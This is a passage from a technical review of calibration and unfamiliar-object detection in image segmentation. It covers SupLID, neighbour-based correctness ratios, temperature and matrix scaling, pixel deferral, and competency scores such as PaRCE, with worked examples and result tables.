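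On the hidden labels of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the sum with ViT-B reached an AP of 88.9 on RoadAnomaly21 without using stand-in outliers. That was the best result in the paper's comparison, although LARAD has since surpassed it. On RoadObstacle21 it reached only 72.7, behind two other methods that used no stand-in outliers. A distant obstacle can be smaller than a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and it then shares a feature vector with the road around it.

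### SupLID

Two pixels can be equally far from their nearest neighbours but have very different surroundings. *SupLID*, published in November 2025, uses a measure of those surroundings called local intrinsic dimension (LID). In a space of d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows in proportion to r^d, where r is its radius. Doubling the radius of a circle on a flat sheet multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a solid ball multiplies its volume by 8. One can therefore estimate the dimension of the data around a point from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance:

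d = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(r₂ / r₁)

Here the number of data points within each radius stands in for the volumes V₁ and V₂. Network features may have hundreds of coordinates but lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *SupLID*, use an estimator that needs only the distances r₁ to r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours, sorted from nearest to furthest:

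LID = −1 / ((1/k) Σ_i ln(r_i / r_k))

If four neighbours are at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the LID estimate is 1.7. If they are at 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, it is 12.5. An object far from all the training data has neighbours at nearly equal distances, so its LID tends to be high. The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so it would be the same if every neighbour were ten times farther away. Four neighbours are too few in practice, and the paper uses 400.

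Because comparing every pixel with every training pixel would be too slow, SupLID first groups pixels into superpixels, small regions of similar colour with about 200 pixels each. For each class, it stores the 400 training superpixels with the lowest LID, on the assumption that these are the most central examples. With 19 classes, the store holds 7,600 feature vectors.

SupLID then multiplies each stored vector by its own LID, so a vector with an LID of 5 ends up five times as far from the origin. Udayangani and colleagues intend the altered set to resemble noise, so that familiar superpixels have a higher LID relative to it than unfamiliar ones, which reverses the usual pattern. The method multiplies this LID by the superpixel's average confidence, such as the log-sum-exp of its logits, and treats a low product as a sign of unfamiliar content. They justify the method by intuition rather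 than derivation, so the case for it depends on its experimental results.

Using a convolutional DeepLabv3+ network without retraining, the method clearly improved on the energy alone:

| Test set | Energy, AP | SupLID, AP | Energy, FPR95 | SupLID, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21, hidden labels | 33.66 | 55.84 | 72.96 | 35.48 |
| RoadObstacle21, hidden labels | 24.81 | 59.77 | 15.54 | 11.72 |
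| RoadAnomaly | 19.54 | 30.34 | 70.16 | 52.52 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, public sample | 16.05 | 24.91 | 41.79 | 50.07 |

The false-alarm rate rose on Lost & Found even though the AP improved. Among networks already trained with stand-in outliers, SupLID helped the weaker ones most. On the hidden labels of RoadAnomaly21, it raised PEBAL's AP from 49.33 to 66.72, but the stronger RPL's only from 83.45 to 84.93. A plain neighbour score from the DeepLabv3+ features and the reduced store had an AP of only 16.98 on RoadAnomaly, consistent with the poor results that Galesso and colleagues got from ResNet-50.

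Udayangani and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method. These are averages over five public test sets:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for each pixel | 31.44 | 40.34 |
| Energy averaged over superpixels | 33.94 | 40.12 |
| SupLID with average distance instead of LID | 39.70 | 38.86 |
| SupLID with randomly chosen stored examples | 42.99 | 35.46 |
| Full SupLID | 45.40 | 33.32 |

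They call the gain from ordinary distance marginal. That is fair for FPR95, but ordinary distance accounted for more than half of the total gain in AP. Choosing the stored examples by LID instead of at random added only 2.4 points. LID seems to help, particularly with false alarms, but results on RoadAnomaly21 suggest that the network matters more. The much simpler neighbour method of Galesso and colleagues, with transformer features, had an AP 33 points higher there.

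### The share of correct neighbours

Distances say how unusual a pixel is. If the stored pixels come from labelled images kept out of training, they can also show how often the network was right on similar pixels. Hagen, Pazdernik and colleagues (2022), in *DBCal*, estimate the probability that a label is correct as a ratio of two densities:

p(y) = ρ_correct(y) / ρ_all(y)

Here y is the network's output for the new pixel, ρ_all is the density of all validation pixels around y, and ρ_correct is the density of the correctly labelled ones. The simplest version uses the k validation pixels nearest to y. Both densities are measured over the same small volume, so the volume cancels and the estimate is the fraction of those k pixels that the network labelled correctly. If 47 of the 50 nearest are correct, the estimate is 0.94.

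The two densities must use the same scale for their ratio to be a probability. The paper defines ρ_correct as the distribution of outputs among correct predictions, which would normally total 1, as ρ_all does. The ratio would then average 1 over all pixels regardless of the network's accuracy, and one would have to multiply it by the overall accuracy to get a probability. Counting neighbours includes that factor automatically.

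Rescaling the features changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio, unlike a single density, does not depend on the features' units. It also estimates correctness directly, so it can correct an overconfident network. Repeated dropout passes measure only how much the network's answers vary. Hagen and colleagues point out that if someone swapped the class labels after training, the network's outputs would stay the same but its answers would be wrong. A ratio computed from labelled validation pixels would reveal the change.

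Hagen and colleagues used one part of their validation data to estimate the densities and another to test them. The ECE was below 0.2% on a simple two-class problem and below 3% on segmentation of microscope images of lithium aluminate, a ceramic used in nuclear reactors. Some of the five classes in those images are very rare, so a low ECE is weak evidence of good calibration on those classes.

Oostrom, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian SegNet for Semantic Segmentation with Improved Interpretation of Microstructural Evolution*, applied the ratio to more of these images and kept only predictions with an estimated probability of at least 95%. Precision and recall here are averages over the five classes:

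| Images | Precision, all pixels | Precision, 95% threshold | Recall, all pixels | Recall, 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irradiated | 71.8% | 97.2% | 71.6% | 47.2% |
| Unirradiated | 83.7% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 55.2% |

On the irradiated samples, the threshold worked as intended but missed many pixels. On the unirradiated ones, it lowered both precision and recall, which shows that a 95% threshold cannot guarantee 95% precision for each class. The probabilities may still have been correct overall, because these averages give rare classes the same weight as common ones. The validation and test pixels also came from different parts of the same five images, so the test included little new material.

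The ratio is unreliable when there are too few relevant neighbours. With 50 independent neighbours, an estimate of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.03, but 50 neighbours from one car in one photograph amount to little more than a single example. Estimating densities also takes more data as the number of dimensions grows, which is one reason to use a handful of class outputs instead of hundreds of features. Even with plenty of neighbours, the ratio describes accuracy under the conditions of the validation images. If those were all taken in clear weather, a similar output in heavy snow will still be assigned the clear-weather accuracy.

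Unfamiliar objects cause the most serious failure. The deer's softmax output, 0.98 for "person", lies among the outputs of real people, most of them correctly labelled, so its ratio will be high. Using feature vectors instead would move the deer away from the people, but the ratio need not fall. One common method estimates each density from the distance to the k-th nearest pixel, which gives

p = (r_all / r_correct)^D

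where D is the number of dimensions, r_all is the distance to the k-th nearest validation pixel, and r_correct is the distance to the k-th nearest correct one. Suppose D is 5 and the distances for some pixel are 0.10 and 0.12. The estimate is 0.40, so the label is probably wrong. For a pixel 10 units further from all the data, the distances would be about 10.10 and 10.12, and the estimate would rise to 0.99. Counting the correct pixels among the k nearest has a similar problem, because it uses those neighbours however far away they are. Counting only within a fixed radius at least exposes the lack of evidence: with no validation pixels in range, the ratio is 0/0.

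## Correcting pixel probabilities after training, from 2020

It is simpler to rescale the network's own confidence than to replace it with an estimate from neighbouring validation pixels. Researchers fit this correction on a calibration set after training, without changing the network's weights.

### Temperature scaling

Networks tend to become overconfident partly because they are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training continues to raise the network's confidence on pixels it already classifies correctly.

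Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling as a remedy for image classifiers. It divides all the logits by one constant T before the softmax:

q = softmax(z / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The fitted temperature gives the lowest cross-entropy on the calibration set. Dividing a pixel's logits by a positive temperature never changes which logit is largest, so every pixel keeps its label.

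Suppose a network distinguishes only road from pavement. At each of 1,000 calibration pixels, the logit of the chosen class is 4 higher than the other, so the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−4)) = 0.98. If 943 of the labels are correct, the best temperature is the one that lowers the confidence to 0.943:

T = 4 / ln(0.943 / 0.057) = 1.43

The same temperature would barely help with the deer. Its logits of 6, 2 and 1 would become 4.2, 1.4 and 0.7, and the confidence in "person" would fall from 0.98 to 0.92.

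### A temperature for each pixel

One temperature cannot fit regions with different error rates. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 pixels lie inside objects and 100 lie on boundaries:

| Pixels | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence at T = 1.43 | Best temperature for this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside objects | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| On boundaries | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 4.72 |

Over all 1,000 pixels, the corrected confidence has an ECE of zero. On the boundaries, it is still 24 percentage points too high.

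In *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020), Ding, Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. On CamVid street scenes, an uncorrected network had an ECE of 7.8% overall but 22.8% within two pixels of a boundary. They therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict a separate temperature T(x) for each pixel x from the image and the logits, minimising cross-entropy on the calibration set as before. Every T(x) is positive, so the predicted labels still don't change.

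The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over the test images. The worst patch is the one with the highest ECE among ten random patches from each image.

| Test images | Region | Uncorrected | One temperature | Local temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Overall | 12.44 | 12.53 | 10.04 |
| COCO | Boundaries | 24.41 | 15.69 | 13.44 |
| COCO | Worst patch | 33.14 | 29.37 | 24.31 |
| CamVid | Overall | 7.79 | 3.45 | 3.40 |
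| CamVid | Boundaries | 22.79 | 12.66 | 11.80 |
| CamVid | Worst patch | 25.35 | 17.69 | 16.61 |
| Brain MRI | Overall | 5.58 | 1.43 | 0.90 |
| Brain MRI | Boundaries | 14.53 | 8.74 | 7.00 |
| Brain MRI | Worst patch | 10.23 | 5.66 | 3.70 |

On CamVid, the single temperature provided most of the improvement. Local temperatures mattered more on COCO, where the photographs vary widely and a single temperature left the overall error unchanged. Boundaries remained poorly calibrated everywhere. When Ding and colleagues used the better probabilities to combine labels transferred from several brain scans, the overlap with the correct segmentation rose only from 81.19% to 81.27%.

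Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration and test images come from the same distribution. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested corrections fitted on Cityscapes on different data: Indian streets and ACDC, a set of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Without correction, calibration error was about forty times higher on ACDC than on Cityscapes. A single temperature fitted on Cityscapes reduced the ACDC error only a little. Local temperatures reduced it markedly, and for some models they did better than a single temperature fitted on ACDC. On Cityscapes, the single temperature worked best. These tests scored only the 19 known classes, so they don't show how well the corrections work on other objects, such as deer.

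### Logits with an arbitrary offset

Temperature scaling treats all classes alike. Guo and colleagues also introduced two more flexible corrections. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and its own added constant. Matrix scaling lets each class's new logit depend on all the old ones:

q = softmax(Wz + b)

Here W is a K × K matrix and b is a list of K constants, so with many classes there are too many numbers to fit. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, matrix scaling fitted 10,100 numbers to 5,000 calibration images. Matrix scaling raised one network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, whereas temperature scaling lowered it to 1.3%.

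Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, examined a different problem. Adding a constant c to all the logits at a pixel leaves the softmax unchanged, but it can alter the output of matrix scaling. The new logits are

W(z + c**1**) + b = Wz + b + cW**1**

where **1** is a list of ones, so W**1** contains the sum of each row of W. If the rows have different sums, the shift favours some classes over others.

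Take two classes, b = 0 and a matrix with rows (1, 0.2) and (0, 0.8). The table shows the probability of the first class at three pixels whose logits differ only by a constant:

| Logits | Softmax | Matrix scaling | Equal row sums | Log-softmax input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| (12, 10) | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| (−8, −10) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The last two columns show the two repairs. One makes all rows of W have the same sum, here by changing the second row to (0.4, 0.8), so a shift adds the same amount to every class. The other keeps the original W but replaces the logits with the logarithms of the softmax outputs. This subtracts the log-sum-exp, L(z), from every logit, so all three pixels have the same input, (−0.13, −2.13). Matrix scaling with this input is already known as Dirichlet calibration.

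Temperature scaling doesn't have this problem, but vector scaling does unless all its multipliers are equal. Local temperature scaling can have it too, because the network that predicts the temperatures takes the raw logits as input. Giving that network log-probabilities instead solves the problem.

In segmentation, the offset can vary between pixels within one image. Kirscher and colleagues measured this by computing the standard deviation of L across each image, which averaged 1.1 on aerial photographs, 2.5 on Cityscapes and 8.8 on brain scans. The repairs could therefore matter in practice, although matrix scaling may also learn to ignore the offset if it varies enough in the calibration images.

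The offset may still be useful, since a low L can mark an unfamiliar object. Kirscher and colleagues acknowledge this use but argue that a correction for probabilities should depend on the offset only if it models the offset explicitly. Repaired matrix scaling applies the same correction to two pixels with the same softmax outputs, even if one has much lower logits. It therefore cannot lower the confidence for the deer without also lowering it for a real person with the same outputs.

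### Corrections that change the mask

In the last row of that table, matrix scaling changes the pixel's label from the first class to the second. It can change labels even without an offset.

Kirscher and colleagues give two reasons why such changes may make the segmentation worse. The calibrator minimises only cross-entropy, while segmentation networks often train partly on the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. The calibrator also learns from far fewer images than the network and can overfit them.

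Forbidding matrix scaling to change labels removes all its extra flexibility over temperature scaling. Kirscher and colleagues proved that W must then have the form λI + **1**cᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and c is any list of K numbers. The term **1**cᵀ adds the same amount to every class's logit, and b must do the same. Both cancel in the softmax, which leaves temperature scaling with T = 1/λ.

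Their solution is to fit a separate matrix for each predicted class. For pixels labelled "person", the calibrator works with the gaps between the person logit and the others, none of which is negative. It multiplies the gaps by a matrix with no negative entries and adds constants that are not negative, so "person" stays on top. Gaps of 1 and 3, for example, might become

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0 and 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.7

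The label is unchanged, but the two runners-up have swapped places. A stricter version sorts the logits and works with the gaps between adjacent ones, which preserves the whole order. With 20 classes, either version fits about 8,000 parameters.

### Tests on streets, brain scans and aerial photographs

Kirscher and colleagues compared the methods on Cityscapes, BraTS MRI scans of brain tumours, and aerial photographs of roads. They averaged the logits of five networks, fitted each calibrator on 50 held-out images or scans, and repeated the test with three random splits. "Boundary error" in the table is a version of ECE that gives more weight to pixels near the edges of the true regions. Dice scores are in percent.

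| Method | Cityscapes ECE | Cityscapes boundary error | Cityscapes Dice | Tumour boundary error | Tumour Dice | Aerial boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.058 | 0.170 | 79.4 | 0.046 | 76.9 | 0.091 |
| One temperature | 0.012 | 0.079 | 79.4 | 0.048 | 76.9 | 0.061 |
| Local temperatures, log-softmax input | 0.010 | 0.075 | 79.4 | 0.090 | 76.9 | 0.040 |
| Matrix | 0.045 | 0.156 | 73.4 | 0.043 | 68.4 | 0.056 |
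| Matrix, equal row sums | 0.034 | 0.098 | 72.8 | 0.033 | 70.2 | 0.057 |
| Matrix, log-softmax input | 0.035 | 0.096 | 70.4 | 0.040 | 67.6 | 0.047 |
| Matrix per class, labels free to change | 0.035 | 0.115 | 74.2 | 0.035 | 74.0 | 0.041 |
| Matrix per class, order preserved | 0.035 | 0.079 | 79.4 | 0.030 | 76.9 | 0.047 |

Both repairs clearly improved the calibration of matrix scaling on Cityscapes. On the tumour scans, the gains could be due to chance, and on the aerial photographs only the log-softmax input helped.

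Both corrections can change the predicted labels. Plain matrix scaling changed 3.8% of the labels on Cityscapes, mostly near boundaries. Of these changes, 50.4% made a correct label wrong and 29.5% made a wrong label correct. On the scans, it changed only 0.1% of the labels, but the tumours are small and the Dice score fell by 8.5 points.

Preserving the order of the classes prevented this damage, usually without making calibration worse. On Cityscapes and the tumour scans, the order-preserving version had a lower boundary error than the unrestricted one. On the aerial photographs, however, the unrestricted version was better calibrated, though it lost one point of Dice. These photographs have only two classes, so the constraint leaves few parameters to fit.

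For street scenes, a single temperature is hard to beat. It had about a third of the ECE of the order-preserving matrices and the same boundary error, and it requires fitting only one number instead of thousands.

The researchers then corrupted the Cityscapes test images with noise, blur, extra brightness, compression or artificial fog, without refitting the calibrators. This table gives the ECE:

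| Method | Clean | Mild corruption | Strong corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| One temperature | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.071 |
| Local temperatures, log-softmax input | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| Matrix | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.110 |
| Matrix, log-softmax input | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.082 |
| Matrix per class, order preserved | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.073 |

The single temperature removed 79% of the error on clean images but only 43% under strong corruption. The corruptions changed the appearance of familiar scenes, so the experiment doesn't show how any of these methods would handle an unknown object. Unlike histogram binning with statistical guarantees, these corrections don't guarantee a limit on the remaining error. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) uses temperature scaling only as a baseline.

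Another option is to train for calibration from the start. In *Average Calibration Error*, Barfoot, Garcia Peraza Herrera and colleagues (2024) added a measure of calibration error to the training loss. On an earlier BraTS collection, this cut the average calibration error by 45% and kept the Dice score at 87%. According to one of the paper's published reviews, the benefit was largely limited to networks trained with a Dice loss, which tends to make them overconfident.

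### Errors too rare for ECE to show

On the tumour scans, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.340 to 0.007, but the boundary error rose from 0.046 to 0.048. The ECE mostly reflects the background, which is easy to classify and fills most of each scan.

Unfamiliar objects, like the obstacles in the road photographs, can also be too rare to affect the ECE much. If 1% of pixels are unfamiliar and the network labels all of them wrongly with a confidence of 0.95, they raise the ECE by at most 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. A network could therefore get all of these pixels wrong and still have the ECE of 0.012 that temperature scaling achieved on Cityscapes.

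Unfamiliar pixels can lower the ECE. If a model labels 99 familiar pixels, each with a confidence of 0.95, and 95 are correct, the accuracy is 0.960 and differs from the confidence by 0.010. Adding one mislabelled unfamiliar pixel at the same confidence lowers the accuracy to exactly 0.95, so the ECE falls to zero. The largest gap in any bin, another common measure, also falls to zero.

Measuring calibration separately on unfamiliar pixels would reveal the failure. None of the labels predicted for these pixels can be right, so their ECE equals their mean confidence. A single temperature can't reduce this ECE without also changing the confidence of familiar pixels, and can't reduce it below 1/K, where K is the number of classes (about 0.05 for 19 classes). A correction needs separate evidence of familiarity to treat the deer differently from a real person, and calibrated competency scores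 are meant to provide it.

### Handing uncertain pixels to a person

Some uses, such as deferral, depend less on calibration. In deferral, a system keeps the predictions with low uncertainty and hands the other pixels to a person. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Saket Maganti, April 2026) studies deferral for marking blood vessels in photographs of the retina. It estimates uncertainty with either 30 dropout passes or test-time augmentation, which runs the network on six flipped or rotated versions of the image and measures how much the predictions vary.

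Maganti compared three rules. The first applies one uncertainty threshold to all images, and the second defers a fixed share of each image. The third multiplies the uncertainty by 1 − c, where c = 2|p − 0.5| and p is the probability of a vessel, which gives more weight to pixels where p is near 0.5.

| Uncertainty | Rule | Pixels deferred | Error rate, all pixels | Error rate, kept pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
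| Dropout | One threshold | 33.4% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Dropout | Fixed share | 25.0% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Dropout | Weighted by 1 − c | 10.9% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| Augmentation | One threshold | 13.2% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| Augmentation | Fixed share | 25.0% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Augmentation | Weighted by 1 − c | 12.1% | 6.4% | 2.9% |

Temperature scaling did not improve these results. The ECE stayed at 0.038 for dropout and rose from 0.037 to 0.039 for augmentation. The paper's results table gives different figures, with rises from 0.035 to 0.043 for dropout and from 0.035 to 0.039 for augmentation. The AUROC for picking out wrongly labelled pixels stayed at 0.722 for dropout and 0.881 for augmentation.

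With two classes, a single temperature does not change how pixels rank by uncertainty, so a system that defers the most uncertain quarter still defers the same pixels. The weighted rule can change slightly because c depends on the rescaled probability. Calibration matters more for a fixed cut-off, such as deferring every pixel with confidence below 0.9, because rescaling changes how many pixels fall below it.

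The argument does not extend to tasks with more than two classes, where even a single temperature can change how pixels rank by confidence. Suppose one pixel has only one non-negligible competing class, 1.5 logits below the top class, and another has 18 competing classes, each 4.5 logits below. Their confidences are 0.82 and 0.83. At T = 2, they become 0.68 and 0.35, which reverses the order. Even with two classes, rescaling each dropout pass before measuring how much the passes differ can also change the order. The unchanged AUROC values suggest that Maganti rescaled only the averaged probability.

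Local temperatures can change how pixels rank by confidence. De Jorge and colleagues found that they made confidence much better at separating correct from incorrect labels on ACDC, but not noticeably better on the other datasets. Maganti's result is therefore good evidence that a single temperature won't improve deferral in a two-class task, but it doesn't show that calibration is irrelevant to deferral in general.

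The experiment also used only 20 test images and one network design, and no person reviewed the deferred pixels. The advantage of augmentation is uncertain too, because the paper reports two different AUROCs for 30 dropout passes, 0.722 in one table and 0.838 in another.

The uncertainty ranked errors almost as well on two other collections of retinal photographs as on the original, with AUROCs of 0.846 and 0.835 compared with 0.850. Those images came from different cameras and patients but still showed retinas. None of the three rules would reliably defer an unfamiliar object that the network labels consistently and with high confidence, such as the deer. Maganti describes the same failure with thin vessels that the network confidently labels as background.

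## Scores that combine familiarity with correctness, from 2024

A deferral rule could catch the deer if its score fell whenever content looked unfamiliar, even when the network was confident. Competency scores do this by multiplying the classifier's confidence by the probability that the input is familiar, to estimate the probability that a label is correct.

### The competency bound

Scores that combine familiarity with correctness go back to *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (Rajendran and LeVine, 2019). *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) uses such a score to look for the parts of an image that make a classifier unreliable.

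Every image X is either familiar or unfamiliar to the classifier, so the probability that its label is correct has two parts:

P(correct | X) = P(correct | X, familiar) × P(familiar | X) + P(correct | X, unfamiliar) × P(unfamiliar | X)

The second product cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

P(correct | X) ≥ P(correct | X, familiar) × P(familiar | X)

Suppose an image has a 0.30 chance of being familiar and, if it is familiar, its label has a 0.95 chance of being right. The bound is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. The true probability equals this bound if the classifier is always wrong on unfamiliar images like this one, but could be as high as 0.985 if it is always right on them.

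Rajendran and LeVine dropped the second product because a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs cannot be estimated from familiar training data, and they preferred to be cautious. For the deer, the dropped product is zero because no label on the list is right. For a known object in new conditions, such as a car in snow, the bound can be much too low. If the classifier still labelled 80% of such images correctly, the true probability in the example would be 0.285 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.845.

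The product also doesn't show which factor is low. A road edge with a confidence of 0.55 and a familiarity of 0.98 scores 0.54, and so does an object with a confidence of 0.98 and a familiarity of 0.55. That may not matter for deferral, but explaining a low score requires both factors.

### Estimating the two factors

The inequality holds for the true probabilities. If either estimate is too high, their product may exceed the real chance of a correct label.

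Rajendran and LeVine estimated both factors from the classifier's feature vectors. For the first, they trained a simple second classifier on those vectors, usually a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. For the second, they fitted a Gaussian to each class, as density methods do, and calculated the share of training inputs that lie further from the class than the new input does. They used the largest share across the classes as the estimate. This is the error-rate claim, not the probability that the input is familiar. Their tests measured only how well the scores ranked predictions.

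Pohland and Tomlin kept the logistic regression for the first factor. For the second, they fed the distances from the class Gaussians into another logistic regression, which outputs a probability that the image is familiar. The correct probability depends on how common unfamiliar images are, which can't be estimated from familiar images alone. Suppose an image's features are ten times as common among unfamiliar images as among familiar ones. The image has a 0.09 chance of being familiar if half of all images are unfamiliar, but a 0.91 chance if only 1% are.

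### Five ways to find the regions responsible

These experiments used an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole photograph. To find out which parts of a photograph lowered its score, Pohland and Tomlin divided it into segments with the Felzenszwalb algorithm, a fast method that groups neighbouring pixels by appearance and needs no training. They scored each segment and copied the score to all its pixels. The resulting map has no detail finer than a segment, so if a segment includes both an obstacle and the ground beside it, both get the same score.

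They compared five methods:

- Cropping divides the image into a grid, without using the segments, and computes the competency score of each cell as if it were a whole image.
- Masking hides everything except one segment and scores what remains.
- Perturbation blurs or overwrites one segment and checks whether the score of the image rises.
- The gradient method measures how strongly the score depends on each pixel and averages the result over each segment.
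- Reconstruction hides one segment and measures how badly a second network fills it in.

The first three methods did poorly, and the other two worked better. The first three show the classifier edited images, such as a lone segment on a blank background. The editing itself may make these images look unfamiliar, which could be one reason for the poor results.

The gradient method relies on the score being a smooth function of the pixel values. If the score is s = a × b, where a is the confidence and b the familiarity, its derivative with respect to a pixel value x is

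∂s/∂x = b × ∂a/∂x + a × ∂b/∂x

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.30, a change in familiarity counts about three times as much as an equal change in confidence. The method therefore responds mainly to familiarity when familiarity is low, which is when it is most needed. However, a large derivative only shows that a small change to the pixel would alter the score, which can also be true of a familiar pixel.

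Reconstruction uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Here the list is the feature vector that the classifier uses for its prediction. The method has four steps:

1. Paint one segment of the image white.
2. Let the autoencoder rebuild the whole image from the painted version.
3. Compare the rebuilt segment with the original pixels.
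4. Use the difference, called the reconstruction loss, as the segment's unfamiliarity score, and repeat for the other segments.

Suppose the autoencoder was trained only on empty lunar landscapes and fills every gap with grey ground of brightness 0.40. If the gap hid real ground of brightness 0.45, the squared error is 0.0025. If it hid an astronaut's white suit of brightness 0.90, the squared error is 0.25, a hundred times as large. Unlike the other four methods, reconstruction doesn't use the competency score, so it can flag an unfamiliar segment that has no effect on the classifier's reliability.

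### Three hand-labelled tests

Pohland and Tomlin marked by hand the pixels showing content missing from the training images. In a simulated lunar landscape, they marked astronauts and buildings. They marked the digit 2 on German signs for a 20 km/h speed limit, because the classifier had trained on limits of 30 km/h and above. In photographs of a park, where the classifier had trained on forest and grass, they marked the area around a pavilion.

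The table shows the percentage of all pixels that each method classified correctly and the percentage of unfamiliar pixels that it found. The last row is an estimate, based on the paper's other figures, of the results if every pixel were given the more common answer.

| Method | Moon, accuracy | Moon, found | Signs, accuracy | Signs, found | Park, accuracy | Park, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
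| Cropping | 71.27 | 70.01 | 22.21 | 54.37 | 37.82 | 48.48 |
| Masking | 84.01 | 33.07 | 47.57 | 20.32 | 34.51 | 29.00 |
| Perturbation | 83.53 | 29.74 | 83.76 | 32.24 | 37.67 | 22.47 |
| Gradients | 82.16 | 51.32 | 83.98 | 60.99 | 77.13 | 81.13 |
| Reconstruction | 96.16 | 88.87 | 92.19 | 58.14 | 75.56 | 79.35 |
| Gradients and reconstruction, averaged | – | – | – | – | 80.09 | 90.26 |
| Same answer for every pixel | about 85 | 0 | about 96 | 0 | about 65 | 100 |

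On the lunar images, reconstruction was the only method more accurate than calling every pixel familiar, and by a wide margin. Its precision was high, at 93.53%, but unfamiliar content covered roughly 15% of the pixels. If obstacles were as rare as in the road photographs of Chan and colleagues, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about four false alarms for every obstacle pixel found.

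The 92.19% accuracy on the signs is misleading because the digit 2 covers only about 3.5% of the pixels. Reconstruction found 58.14% of the digit's pixels with a precision of 26.20%, so nearly three of every four pixels it flagged were familiar. The gradient method had half the precision of reconstruction.

In the park, gradients and reconstruction did about equally well, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 80.09%. The average found more unfamiliar pixels than either method alone, but also flagged 38% of the familiar ones.

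The misses tended to involve unfamiliar things that resemble familiar ones. Both methods tended to treat gravel in the park as familiar, because it looks like the dirt and short grass in the training images. On the sign, the gradient method often rated the 0 as less familiar than the 2, which looks much like a 3, a digit very familiar to the classifier. On the moon, the gradient method also had trouble with dark structures that blended into the shadows. The familiarity hypothesis predicts such misses for objects made of familiar parts. The segmentation algorithm caused further errors because it often divided the signs and park scenes in strange ways.

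Pohland and Tomlin also tried ten established methods for showing which pixels led a classifier to its label. On the lunar images, none of these found more than 39% of the unfamiliar pixels, so they are a poor way to find what the model has not seen. Gradients and reconstruction were also fast, taking less than 0.1 seconds per lunar image on a laptop processor.

### PaRCE

Reconstruction losses have no fixed scale, so they cannot directly serve as the familiarity factor in the bound. In *PaRCE* (probabilistic and reconstruction-based competency estimation), Pohland and Tomlin (2024) convert these losses into numbers between 0 and 1.

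For a whole image, an autoencoder gives a reconstruction loss ℓ. Held-out familiar images give the mean loss μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for each class c. The estimated probability of familiarity for that class is

F_c = 1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and z is an adjustable constant. The competency score weights these values by the softmax outputs p_c and multiplies the result by the largest softmax output:

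score = p_max × Σ_c p_c F_c

Suppose there is one relevant class, with a mean loss of 0.020, a standard deviation of 0.005 and z = 0. An image with an average loss gets a familiarity of almost 1. At a loss of 0.035, which only about one familiar image in 740 would exceed, the familiarity is still 0.84. It falls to 0.50 at 0.040 and to 0.16 at 0.045. The formula acts as a soft threshold at 2μ_c + zσ_c, and raising z makes it more lenient.

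The probabilistic reasoning behind the formula is weaker than its form suggests, so evidence that the score is useful has to come from experiments. The derivation first treats the softmax outputs as class probabilities for an image known to be familiar, then uses them without that condition. In an open peer review, Martin (2025) found the theory too hard to follow to judge whether the score was valid.

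Pohland and Tomlin tested it on the same three kinds of scene. The table gives the AUROC for separating correctly labelled images from wrongly labelled ones, and from images with unfamiliar content:

| Score | Moon, wrong labels | Moon, unfamiliar | Signs, wrong labels | Signs, unfamiliar | Park, wrong labels | Park, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
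| Softmax, temperature-scaled | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| PaRCE | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

PaRCE was excellent at finding unfamiliar images among the moon and park images, but on the park images it was barely better than chance at finding wrong labels. Multiplying by familiarity can disrupt the ranking of familiar images, because some are harder to reconstruct than others for reasons unrelated to their labels. On the sign images, multiplying by familiarity made no difference to either result.

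### Why matching the mean is not calibration

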